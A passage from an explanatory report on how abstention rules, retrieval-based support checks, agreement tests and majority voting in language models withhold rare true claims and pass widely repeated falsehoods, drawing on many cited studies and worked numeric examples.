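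Part of the difference between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A model gets credit for encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks, with about a hundred words of helpful text, but it gets credit for recall only if it passes all four questions. By the figures above, GPT-5 recalled about 65% of the facts it had encoded. When only the two questions in the original direction counted (who was the bassist?), it recalled 82.9%. An abstention rule deals with one question at a time, so this looser standard is closer to what a user would experience. The gap between popular and obscure facts is harder to explain by the definitions, because both groups faced the same tests.

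A subject's popularity affects some models more than others. When Giordano and Razniewski asked models to list what they knew about 600 subjects, DeepSeek V3.2 stated 35% of the reference facts about the subjects with the fewest Wikidata statements and 47% of those about the subjects with the most. Llama 4 Scout stated about 9% in every group.

### Right answers that models do not produce

Models sometimes store an answer but fail to produce it even when asked many times. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. They paired every correct answer to a question with every incorrect one, and measured a model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher.

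Answers were scored using either the model's output probabilities or a small classifier, called a probe, that read the model's internal activity. Knowledge is "hidden" if the probe ranks answers better than any score based on the outputs. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, measured knowledge was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best output-based score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

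For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers was right. The researchers then added the right answer to the list, and for 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong one. In 7.2% of questions, the probe did this even though the model gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" a probability of 0.012. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, but with a score of only 0.465. With a threshold of 0.5, a rule based on output probability would allow the false answer, and a rule based on the probe's score would withhold the true answer even though the probe ranked it first.

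In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (October 2026), Sok, Yeom and colleagues looked for the point at which recall fails. They gave 16 open models the first token (a word or part of a word) of the right answer and let them continue. On questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy.

The first token also hints at the answer. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may guess Paris without having known it. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that fit the same type of answer and to which the model assigned about the same probability. They used only questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's top candidates. Four models continued the correct token more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases,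 compared with 50% expected by chance. This is evidence of some stored knowledge, but the modest preference suggests that part of the improvement came from the hint.

The first-token test is useful only as a diagnostic, because supplying the first token requires already having the right answer. When the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and choose by its confidence, accuracy rose little because the model was usually more confident in its original wrong start.

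### From weak recall to a withheld truth

All three studies measured recall, but none applied an abstention threshold and counted the true claims it withheld. The conclusion that a threshold suppresses true claims is therefore an inference from their results.

Most recall failures in these studies are wrong answers, which makes the inference less direct. If GPT-5 names the wrong bassist and a rule withholds the name, the rule has withheld a false claim. The model never produced the true claim, so the failure does not lower retention. Users still don't learn the fact, but lowering the threshold would only give them the wrong name.

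A threshold suppresses a true claim when the model gives the right answer with a low score. WikiProfile counts many such answers as successes. A model that answers a question correctly on five of eight attempts passes the recall test, but a rule that requires seven matching answers would withhold the claim. When Calderon and colleagues tried stricter cut-offs, up to a grade of 0.99, recall failures accounted for a larger share of the errors. Models therefore recall some stored facts only part of the time, which is when the rule in the invented example withholds true claims. But this check covered all the facts together, so it does not show how much more often the rule would withhold obscure ones.

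Models may be no less confident in obscure answers than in popular ones. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that in multiple-choice tests, average confidence stayed between about 0.54 and 0.59 whether the model chose an obscure or a popular option. Accuracy was 45% for obscure choices and 3% for popular ones. The 3% accuracy suggests that most of the popular options were wrong answers placed as traps, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary questions. They do show that an obscure answer need not get a low confidence score. In such a test, a confidence threshold might withhold obscure and popular choices at similar rates and still let through many wrong popular ones.

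The inference is reasonable for scores based on agreement among repeated answers, because those scores depend directly on how reliably a model recalls a fact. It is weaker for other scores. A model may also decline to answer because it does not recognise a name, even if it has stored facts about the subject.

### Beyond Wikipedia

WikiProfile probably overstates how well models store rare facts. Developers tend to favour Wikipedia in training text, and Calderon and colleagues deliberately selected facts that models were likely to have encoded. They took these facts from the opening paragraphs of articles and used a search engine to discard questions without a single clear answer. Even the least-viewed fifth of the pages covers subjects that someone considered worth an article, so the test would exclude a decision recorded only in a village council's minutes.

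Page views are also a rough measure of rarity, since they reflect how many people read about a subject, not how many documents mention it. Calderon and colleagues expect that a more direct measure would show larger gaps between popular and rare facts.

For facts with one source, both storage and recall may be worse than the 94.5% and 63.3% that Gemini 3 Pro achieved on obscure pages. A threshold would not necessarily suppress more of these facts, because abstaining loses almost nothing if the model never stored the fact. The greatest losses should come from facts that appear often enough for a model to learn but too rarely for it to recall reliably. Wikipedia's less-read pages may contain many of these.

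### Thinking as a remedy

Thinking before answering can help a model recall a fact it has stored. In models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues classed as encoded but not directly recalled, compared with at most 20% of the facts that the models had not encoded. Thinking also helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20.1 points for obscure facts and 11.3 for popular ones, narrowing the gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

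Reasoning can help a model answer a factual question even when the question needs no reasoning. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two causes: the extra computation helps, and recalling related facts leads the model to the answer. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a set of short factual questions still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Related facts helped when the model was asked for the tenth king of Nepal. It gave a wrong answer when it responded immediately, but the correct one after listing the kings in order.

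Those related facts can be false. On the same questions, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of this difference arises because harder questions cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

Thinking can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, tested the model Qwen3-8B on trivia questions. Thinking changed its answer from wrong to right on 11.7% of the questions and from right to wrong on 7.5%, so accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. A cautious developer might have the model answer both with and without thinking, and abstain when the two answers differ. That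 rule would withhold the right answer to every question in these two groups, or 19% of all the questions.

Switching thinking on is different from making a model think for longer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models at several lengths of reasoning and found that longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most of them, and often increased wrong answers. On SimpleQA, wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer when it reasoned less.

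Longer reasoning had therefore made the model abstain less often without helping it recall many more facts. In one case, gpt-oss-20b began with a tentative date, invented supporting details and became fairly sure of the date, which was wrong. Where longer reasoning reduced errors, as it did for Grok-3 mini, the model had mostly declined to answer instead of answering wrongly. On SimpleQA, only about 7% of the eliminated errors became correct answers.

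Facts that a model never learned are a particular danger, because computation cannot supply them. Invented concepts are the extreme case, since there is nothing to recall. Jung and Gonen found that reasoning models made up answers about invented concepts more often than other models. More reasoning did not always make this worse, since gpt-oss-20b made up fewer answers at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one.

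Training may make reasoning more useful for recall. Ma and Hewitt (*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, 2026) found that reasoning models do not use their best reasoning for recall by default, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, can improve this reasoning.

Whether thinking also helps more true claims pass a threshold depends on the model and the score. Calderon and colleagues found that in most of the models trained to think, thinking made right answers more consistent across attempts, which should help them pass a rule based on agreement. In the larger Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, the right answer appeared at least once for more questions but consistently for fewer, so the same agreement rule could withhold more true claims than before. A developer who turns thinking on should therefore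 recalibrate the threshold using answers given after thinking, and check retention separately for rare facts.

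## Retrieved documents as the evidence for a claim

A system with a search tool can base its evidence score for a claim on documents instead of on the model's recall. The score then depends on what people have written down and whether the search finds it.

### From answer to label

Many of these systems build on FActScore, a 2023 method for measuring how much of a long answer is true. With a deletion step added, the process has four steps:

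1. A language model splits the answer into claims that each state one thing.
2. The software searches for passages about each claim or its subject.
3. A model compares the claim with the best-ranked passages and labels it.
4. The system keeps the supported claims and deletes the rest, or declines the whole question if too little remains.

FActScore stops after the third step because its purpose is to grade models. A system that adds the fourth step will delete claims that were wrongly graded as unsupported.

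Braslavski and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5's account of Tropical Storm Edouard claimed that the storm never reached hurricane strength. Neither the storm's Wikipedia article nor a Wikipedia search supported the claim, but other pages that linked to the article did. A rule that checked only the first two sources would have deleted the claim.

A claim can fail the check in three ways:

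| Label | What the search returned | How a true claim can get this label |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | A passage that conflicts with the claim | The source is wrong, or the checking model misreads it |
| Unsupported | Passages about the subject that do not settle the claim | The page leaves out the detail, or the right passage ranks too low |
| Not found | Nothing usable about the subject | No document is online, or the search misses it |

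Checkers often merge these labels. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a fact-checking test in ten African languages and English, uses "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information", the last of which combines the last two rows. FActScore has only "supported" and "not supported", so a rule based on it treats a claim that no document mentions the same as one that a document disproves.

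Merging the labels can hide a large difference. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims they checked, contradicted 1.2% and did not settle the other 30.5%. Keeping only supported claims would delete almost a third of the total, though Wikipedia contradicted very few of those deleted. If the supported claims are true, this rule would keep about 69% of the true claims if every unsettled claim was true, and close to 100% if none was. The real figure is probably in between, since models may well make more mistakes on details that an encyclopedia omits.

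The "contradicted" label is not fully reliable either. A human annotator reviewed 99 of the labeled claims, 33 for each label, and found only 24 contradicted claims among them, so at least nine of the 33 "contradicted" labels were wrong. Sources also contain errors. Braslavski and colleagues found the length of the Chicago River listed as 1.6 miles in Wikidata and 156 miles in Wikipedia.

### A two-source rule

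Some rules require more than one source. Suppose a system asserts a claim only if it retrieves at least two documents that state it, and that the number of such documents follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. If the mean number is m, the chance of passing is one minus the chances of retrieving no mention or exactly one:

P(pass) = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m).

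The means below are invented. The last column shows what happens if a weaker search finds only half as many mentions.

| Claim | Mean mentions retrieved | Passes with one source required | Passes with two required | Two required, weaker search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare truth | 0.5 | 39% | 9% | 3% |
| Common truth | 5 | 99% | 96% | 71% |
| Repeated falsehood | 3 | 95% | 80% | 44% |

The two-source rule withholds 91% of the rare truths and 4% of the common ones, and it passes the falsehood about nine times as often as the rare truth. The falsehood would still pass more often if the rule required one source or five, because in this model a claim with a higher mean number of mentions is more likely to meet any threshold.

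The order therefore comes from the means and from the assumption that every document repeating a claim counts as support. The model also treats mentions as independent, although web pages often copy one another. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) built the *WildHallucinations* test from subjects that people had asked chatbots about. They inspected the web pages retrieved for 100 subjects and found that some pages repeated the same information.

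Suppose each mention of the common truth is a separate report, but every mention of the falsehood copies a single original. A rule that counted only originals would still pass the common truth 96% of the time and would never pass the falsehood. It would still pass the rare truth at most 9% of the time, because removing copies does not create a second source. Detecting copies therefore helps block repeated falsehoods without making thinly documented truths more likely to pass.

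The example also assumes the same mean number of mentions for every rare truth. If half of them averaged one mention and the other half had none, the overall mean would still be 0.5 and about 13% of rare truths would pass, all from the first half. The rule also ignores documents that dispute a claim. Counting them against the claim would block many falsehoods and some disputed truths.

### What thin sources cost

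Braslavski and colleagues measured how support for claims varies with the subject's popularity. Three language models wrote about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. Software checked each claim against the subject's Wikipedia page, then again with Wikipedia search results added. The table shows the share of GPT-5's English claims that the checker marked supported. The most-read group is the few subjects that drew the first third of page views in their category, and the least-read group is the many that drew the last third.

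| Subject | Most read, own page | Most read, with search | Least read, own page | Least read, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 74% | 66% | 50% | 53% |
| Disasters | 88% | 76% | 63% | 62% |
| Cars | 77% | 67% | 63% | 59% |

Some of the drop between popular and obscure subjects reflects real mistakes. When Braslavski and colleagues compared the models' river lengths with Wikidata, Llama's average error was 7% for the rivers people read about most and 63% for those they read about least. GPT-5's error rose much less, from 10% to 17%, while its supported share on rivers fell from 74% to 50%. This suggests missing evidence explains part of GPT-5's drop, though one kind of fact is not enough to determine how much.

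Adding search results, which should help recover true claims about obscure subjects, raised the share of supported claims about the least-read subjects by one to five points for the two smaller models, Llama and Qwen. The results for GPT-5 were mixed, and the supported share fell for every model on the most-read subjects. A likely reason is that the checker used only the five best-ranked paragraphs, so paragraphs from other pages could displace useful ones. The results were much worse in Chinese, where the supported share of GPT-5's claims about the least-read disasters fell from 39% to 15%. The claims had not changed, so an abstention rule would have deleted many more of them just because the system searched more widely.

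These figures probably understate the problem for the most obscure subjects. Braslavski and colleagues left out very short articles and those that Wikipedia editors had marked as stubs, because these articles gave too little evidence for checking claims. Of the 40,914 rivers with an English article, only 17,783 had one that was not a stub.

The share of claims marked as supported is calculated over true and false claims together, so it doesn't measure how many true claims are retained. Vu, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) come closer to measuring this in *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*. They had two models write biographies in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali, and native speakers used the whole web to decide which facts were true. They then compared these judgments with the labels from an automatic checker, which used either the subject's Wikipedia page in that language or a Google search.

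The table gives retention and leak rates for facts written by Gemini Pro, calculated from the published shares of true and false facts that the checker accepted. The middle column, calculated from published scores, shows how many true facts a native speaker could support from one Wikipedia page.

| Language | Retention, checker with Wikipedia | Retention, person with Wikipedia | Retention, checker with web search | Leak rate, Wikipedia | Leak rate, web search |
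|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 73% | 91% | 89% | 18% | 45% |
| Arabic | 75% | 87% | 88% | 15% | 37% |
| Bengali | 53% | 69% | 88% | 3% | 19% |

With Wikipedia as the source, the checker would withhold 47% of the true facts in Bengali and 27% in Spanish. A person reading the Spanish page could support 91% of the true facts, so most of the Spanish loss came from the checker's search and judgement. In Bengali, a person could support only 69%, so most of the loss came from gaps in Wikipedia. Web search nearly closed the gap between the languages, but it also let through many more false facts. Results for GPT-4's facts were similar. The checker kept 74% in Spanish and 54% in Bengali with Wikipedia, and about 90% in both with web search.

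This is good evidence that thin sources suppress true claims, but it covers only 32 people per language and uses models from 2024. The native speakers also relied on the web, so a true fact with no trace online would probably have counted as false. The 88% for Bengali therefore does not measure anything about facts that exist only on paper.

Wikipedia's small language editions leave many such gaps. *FactNet* (2026), a database of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, covers 316 languages. The 151 languages with fewer than 10,000 Wikipedia articles account for 2.9% of its fact records, while the 71 with at least 100,000 account for 84.3%.

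*Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used Wikipedia articles in eight languages other than English to estimate the accuracy of biographies. The estimates got worse as the articles got shorter, but pooling the articles from all eight editions brought the average error close to zero. Pooling cannot help when the only article on a subject is short.

Search can also miss a document that exists. The health documents in Azime and colleagues' test are translations of the same World Health Organization articles, so each language has the same information. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, one search model scored 0.298 in English but averaged 0.222 in the African languages. A true claim could therefore count as "not found" even though the collection contains a page that confirms it.

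Wikipedia is also an imperfect standard for support. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) found that about 27% of the annotated main-text claims in articles about notable people had no support in the publicly accessible sources cited for them. A checker that accepts Wikipedia as evidence would pass those claims, but one that requires the original source would delete them. Some of the claims are surely true, but the study didn't check which.

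### When the documents cannot answer the question

A system can also decide whether to abstain before it has a claim to check, by testing whether the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, which need not be correct because the system does not have the correct answer to compare it with. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because it could mean Paris in France or Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

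A language model applied this definition with 93% accuracy on 115 examples labelled by people. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Sometimes the model had learned the answer in training, or the passages filled a gap in what it had learned. Others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, or labelling errors.

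Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient withholds every right answer the model would have given in those cases. Suppose the context is sufficient for half of 100 questions, and the model gets 80% of those and 40% of the others right. The rule keeps 40 of the 60 right answers, so retention is 67%. Joren and colleagues call this approach "heavy-handed". They instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence in a single score, which lets a confident model answer even when the context is insufficient. This raised selective accuracy by 2 to 10% for some models. They did not report results by rarity, but the confidence part of the score would help least with rare facts that the model recalls weakly.

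Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, takes a stricter approach that combines two ways of abstaining. The prompt tells the model to abstain if the evidence is insufficient, and a separate program, called the gate, blocks any answer with a "support deficit" S above 0.55, where

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3.

A is the share of three repeated answers that agree, P is how much the answer stays the same when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied documents. Each ranges from 0 to 1. If every content word appears in the documents, C is 1, and A and P need to total only 0.35 for the answer to pass. Without documents, C is 0, and A and P must total 1.35.

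Hintsanen gave three OpenAI models 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a question set about common misconceptions, with no documents. The questions have known answers, but the test counted every answer, even a correct one, as a hallucination. Without an abstention rule, the models answered every question. With the combined design, they abstained on 98% to 100%, so it withheld nearly all of their answers, whether or not they were true. Hintsanen states that the test measures whether the design enforces abstention, not whether the answers are true. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) likewise treats abstaining as the only correct response when the context lacks the answer.

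This standard makes sense for a system that answers questions about a contract or a patient's file, where the model's general knowledge is no substitute for the document. For a general assistant, it would suppress common truths along with rare ones whenever the search failed.

Documents can also make the gate too lenient. In ten questions where two sources contradicted each other, the gate alone let GPT-4o answer seven, because the model picked one source and repeated its answer consistently. The gate could therefore pass one side of a dispute while withholding a well-known fact that had no document attached. The prompt made GPT-4o decline those seven questions, but also one of ten that the documents did answer. With so few questions, these results are more illustrations than reliable rates.

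### What search adds

The case for requiring documents is that retrieval also supplies rare facts that a model would otherwise get wrong. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao et al.) found that models without search did much worse on rarer subjects, and that the drop was smaller for models with search. However, one of the four search models tested made fewer errors with web access switched off.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without search. On average, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered the rate of correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. One reason is that documents seldom mention that something is unknown. Only 13% to 22% of the material retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. When all the retrieved material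 indicated this, the models abstained about 90% of the time or more.

For rare truths, search can add more correct answers than a support rule deletes. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 obscure questions right from memory and 50 right with search, and the rule then deletes ten of those right answers. Users receive 40 true answers instead of 30, even though the rule keeps only 80% of the right answers. This is a strong argument for search but a weaker one for the rule, because search alone would have given users 50. Losing those ten is justified only if the rule also removes enough false answers.

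Retention also depends on whether the model writes before or after it searches. A model that writes from retrieved pages gets many of its rare claims from those pages, so a support check should pass most of them. A model that writes from memory may state true facts that its later search cannot find, and the check would delete them. The first model would then retain a larger share of its rare claims, though it might never state some of the facts that the second loses.

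### Stating the support instead of deleting the claim

A system could go further than the general warning discussed earlier by keeping a thinly supported claim and stating the evidence for it. It might write "The council's minutes, the only source found, record that it closed the footbridge", or "No source found; this is from the model's memory". Wikipedia editors already do something similar when they mark a statement "citation needed" and leave it in place. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026) reports that more than 550,000 English articles had this mark in September 2025. The paper also describes software that scores how well an article's references cover the statements that need them, to help organisations that reuse Wikipedia's text judge how verifiable it is.

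Such a label is useful only if readers can tell what it implies about truth, and "unsupported" can mean very different things. Zhao and colleagues manually checked facts that their software had marked unsupported and found that 19% to 27%, depending on the model, were not actual mistakes. In Vu and colleagues' results, about 95% of the GPT-4 facts that the checker failed to support from Bengali Wikipedia were true. A reader who saw the same word in both cases would trust the first group too much or the second too little. The label should therefore name the source searched, and developers should measure how often claims with each label are true, separately for rare and common subjects. (Statistical methods can also set thresholds on these support scores.)

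A label that counts sources has the same problem as the two-source rule. "Three sources" looks reassuring even if all three copied the same mistake, so the system would need to identify the original source. Readers may also start to ignore warnings they see often. In GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia articles, nearly a third of claims would carry a warning if the system flagged every claim that could not be settled using Wikipedia.

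Related research on interfaces only partly shows how readers respond to these labels. *WikiGap* (2025) describes a tool that shows readers of English Wikipedia facts from other language editions. Several participants wanted more languages, especially for pages about subjects from places where those languages are spoken. The paper also warns that the tool could bring misinformation into English from editions vulnerable to organised disinformation. The study shows some demand for facts that one edition lacks, but the tool did not grade the support for the facts it added, so the study did not test whether people correctly interpret a label such as "one source".

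Whether to label or delete a claim should also depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A labelled claim about a footbridge does little harm if it is wrong. But someone may act on an unsupported drug dose despite the warning, so the system should withhold the dose and direct the reader to a pharmacist.

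## Widely repeated falsehoods and agreement tests

A popular error can pass a document check because people have copied it onto many pages. It can also pass an agreement test, which uses no documents, if the model learned the error from those pages and repeats it every time it is prompted. An agreement test could therefore let through a common falsehood and withhold a rare truth that the model produces only some of the time.

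### How agreement tests work

An agreement test asks a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and abstains if the answers scatter. The system groups the answers by meaning, so that "Harrisburg" and "It's Harrisburg, PA" count as the same answer. A common method puts two answers in one group if each implies the other. The simplest evidence score is the largest group's share of the answers. Semantic entropy takes every group into account:

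H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is a group's share of the answers and the sum runs over all groups. It is 0 when every answer agrees and rises as they scatter, so low entropy counts as strong evidence.

The invented example below applies the earlier rule that at least eight of ten answers must agree.

| Question | Answers, grouped by meaning | Largest share | Semantic entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
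| What is the capital of France? | Paris 10 | 100% | 0 | Asserts a truth |
| What is the capital of Pennsylvania? | Philadelphia 9, Harrisburg 1 | 90% | 0.33 | Asserts a falsehood |
| What did the village council close? | The footbridge 5, the car park 2, three others 1 each | 50% | 1.36 | Withholds a truth |
| Who chaired the council? | Six wrong names: 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 30% | 1.70 | Withholds a falsehood |

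The test handles Paris and the council's chair correctly. But Philadelphia scores better than the footbridge on both measures, because the test measures how reliably the model repeats an answer, and a model can learn to repeat a mistake reliably. Only 10% of the answers name Harrisburg, the real capital. Terven and colleagues explain that semantic entropy targets arbitrary errors and can miss consistent, systematic ones.

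Losing Harrisburg lowers retention only if Harrisburg was a candidate claim. It may be one if the system proposes a single answer and uses the others only to check it, and the rule then withholds a true claim. If the system always proposes the most frequent answer, Harrisburg never becomes a candidate. A voting system can therefore have good retention figures even if the vote discards many correct answers.

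### Errors that a model repeats

The best-known test of popular errors is TruthfulQA, a 2021 set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. In the original experiments, the best model answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models generally did worst. The test is now mainly of historical interest because its questions and answers have been online for years. A current model's high score could reflect memorisation and would be weak evidence of how it handles misconceptions outside the test.

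A more direct approach is to look for wrong answers that a model gives every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared a model's default answer to each question with 15 sampled answers. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Other errors were much less common in larger models, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Agreement tests may therefore catch a smaller share of larger models' errors.

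Tan and colleagues also tested whether various scores could separate correct answers from each kind of error. The table shows their results, averaged across four models and two question sets. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Evidence score | Against scattered errors | Against self-consistent errors |
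|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Model's own judgement of its answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy almost follows from the definition, since Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the answers never disagreed. The drop in the other scores is more informative, because the definition doesn't require it. It suggests that a model's probabilities and self-assessments often favour these errors too.

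This is good evidence that a model's outputs can strongly support a falsehood. It is weaker evidence about widely repeated falsehoods, because Tan and colleagues did not establish where the errors came from. They suggest misconceptions in the training text and biases from later training as possible causes.

### Errors that models share

A second model may fail to catch the first one's errors because models often make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company,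 and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade other models. This method overrated models less accurate than the grader because it marked an answer correct whenever both models made the same mistake. An abstention rule that uses a second model as a checker could likewise accept misconceptions that both models share.

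Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If n forecasts have equally variable errors and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

times the variance of one forecast. With three forecasts and a correlation of 0.77, this is 0.85, so averaging removes only 15% of the variance. Three independent forecasts would remove 67%. Part of the correlation may be unavoidable, since even excellent forecasters will be wrong together when something surprising happens.

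Shared training text is probably not the only reason models make the same errors. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, showed models random strings of 32 characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A second model can help, and may help more on open-ended questions, where it has to produce its own answer. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error in Tan and colleagues' experiment, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This is compatible with the 60% figure from Kim and colleagues, who counted only questions that both models got wrong and offered three wrong options. Llama, by contrast, could answer correctly, vary its answers or make a different mistake.

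### Correct answers that lose the vote

Asking more times does not rescue a correct answer that the model gives less often than a wrong one. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as the number of independent samples grows, the chance that the correct answer gets more votes than a given wrong answer approaches 1 if the correct answer is more likely and 0 if it is less likely. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives a limit on how long a less likely correct answer can survive:

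chance that it wins < exp(−N(√q − √p)²).

Here N is the number of samples, p is the probability of the correct answer and q is the probability of a wrong answer that is more likely. If p is 0.3 and q is 0.6, the limit falls from 60% with 10 samples to 8% with 50 and 0.6% with 100, so more sampling makes the system more likely to settle on the wrong answer.

Voting among different models can also override a correct minority. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14%, some model chose the right answer but the vote did not. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the outvoted right answers were probably lucky guesses, since 15 models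 have many chances to guess correctly. The best model would also have been hard to identify without an answer key.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues polled five open models 25 times each on yes-or-no questions and found no voting method that consistently beat a single answer. On BoolQ, a set of factual questions, voting among one model's own answers raised its accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9%, but three other models hardly changed. The test used only 100 BoolQ questions, so small differences mean little.

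Weighting votes by estimated accuracy recovers some outvoted answers, but not many. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) selected questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, on which at least two of four strong models chose the same wrong option. An ordinary vote got 17.2% of these right, partly because the selection limited the correct answer to at most two of the four votes. Giving more weight to models that seemed more accurate, without using an answer key, raised the figure to 24.8%.

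### When agreement helps on average

Defenders of agreement tests can reply that most minority answers are wrong. If a question has one right answer and ten samples give five different answers, at least four of those answers are wrong, and often all five are. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, sampled 16 answers to each of 150 competition mathematics questions. They found that when the majority vote was wrong, the right answer was often absent from the samples, so there was no correct minority to protect.

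Whether voting helps overall depends on how many questions the model usually gets right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a system takes the majority vote of 25 independent samples. If each sample has a 60% chance of being right, the vote is right about 85% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the vote is right only about 15% of the time. The gain and the loss are both about 25 points, so in this example voting raises average accuracy as long as the model is usually right on more than half the questions. Most models are on most subjects, but voting can still lower accuracy on a group of questions while raising the average.

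Ai and colleagues prove that majority voting is the best way to combine answers from equally accurate sources, such as repeated samples from one model. The basic proof assumes that the sources answer independently once the right answer is fixed. This assumption fails on questions where the model nearly always repeats a misconception.

By the earlier equation for selective accuracy, an abstention rule raises accuracy only if its retention is higher than its leak rate. For the earlier example of a rare fact that a model recalls on 70% of attempts, the eight-out-of-ten rule has a retention of 38%. If we assume for simplicity that some of the model's wrong answers are self-consistent and always pass, while the rest vary between attempts and never pass, the leak rate is the share of wrong answers that are self-consistent.

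| Share of wrong answers that are self-consistent | Accuracy before the rule | Accuracy after the rule | Rare truths withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| 38% | 60% | 60% | 62% |
| 50% | 60% | 53% | 62% |

For common facts, where the rule retains 99% of true claims, it would raise accuracy unless nearly every error was self-consistent. The reply can therefore be right about a system as a whole but wrong about an obscure subject surrounded by popular myths. Even where the rule works well on rare facts, in this example it withholds most of the true ones and passes every self-consistent falsehood.

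### Less common accounts in model memory

An agreement test can keep a less common account only if the model has retained it. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models remember more than one account of an obscure fact. They searched web pages that a standard quality filter would discard and looked for pages that disagreed. They kept a question only if independent, authoritative sources supported both accounts, which left 1,094 questions. For example, sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 or 27 August 1910. The models had no access to documents and were prompted to state every value they recalled from reputable sources.

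| Model | Gave both accounts | Gave only one | Gave neither, or a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
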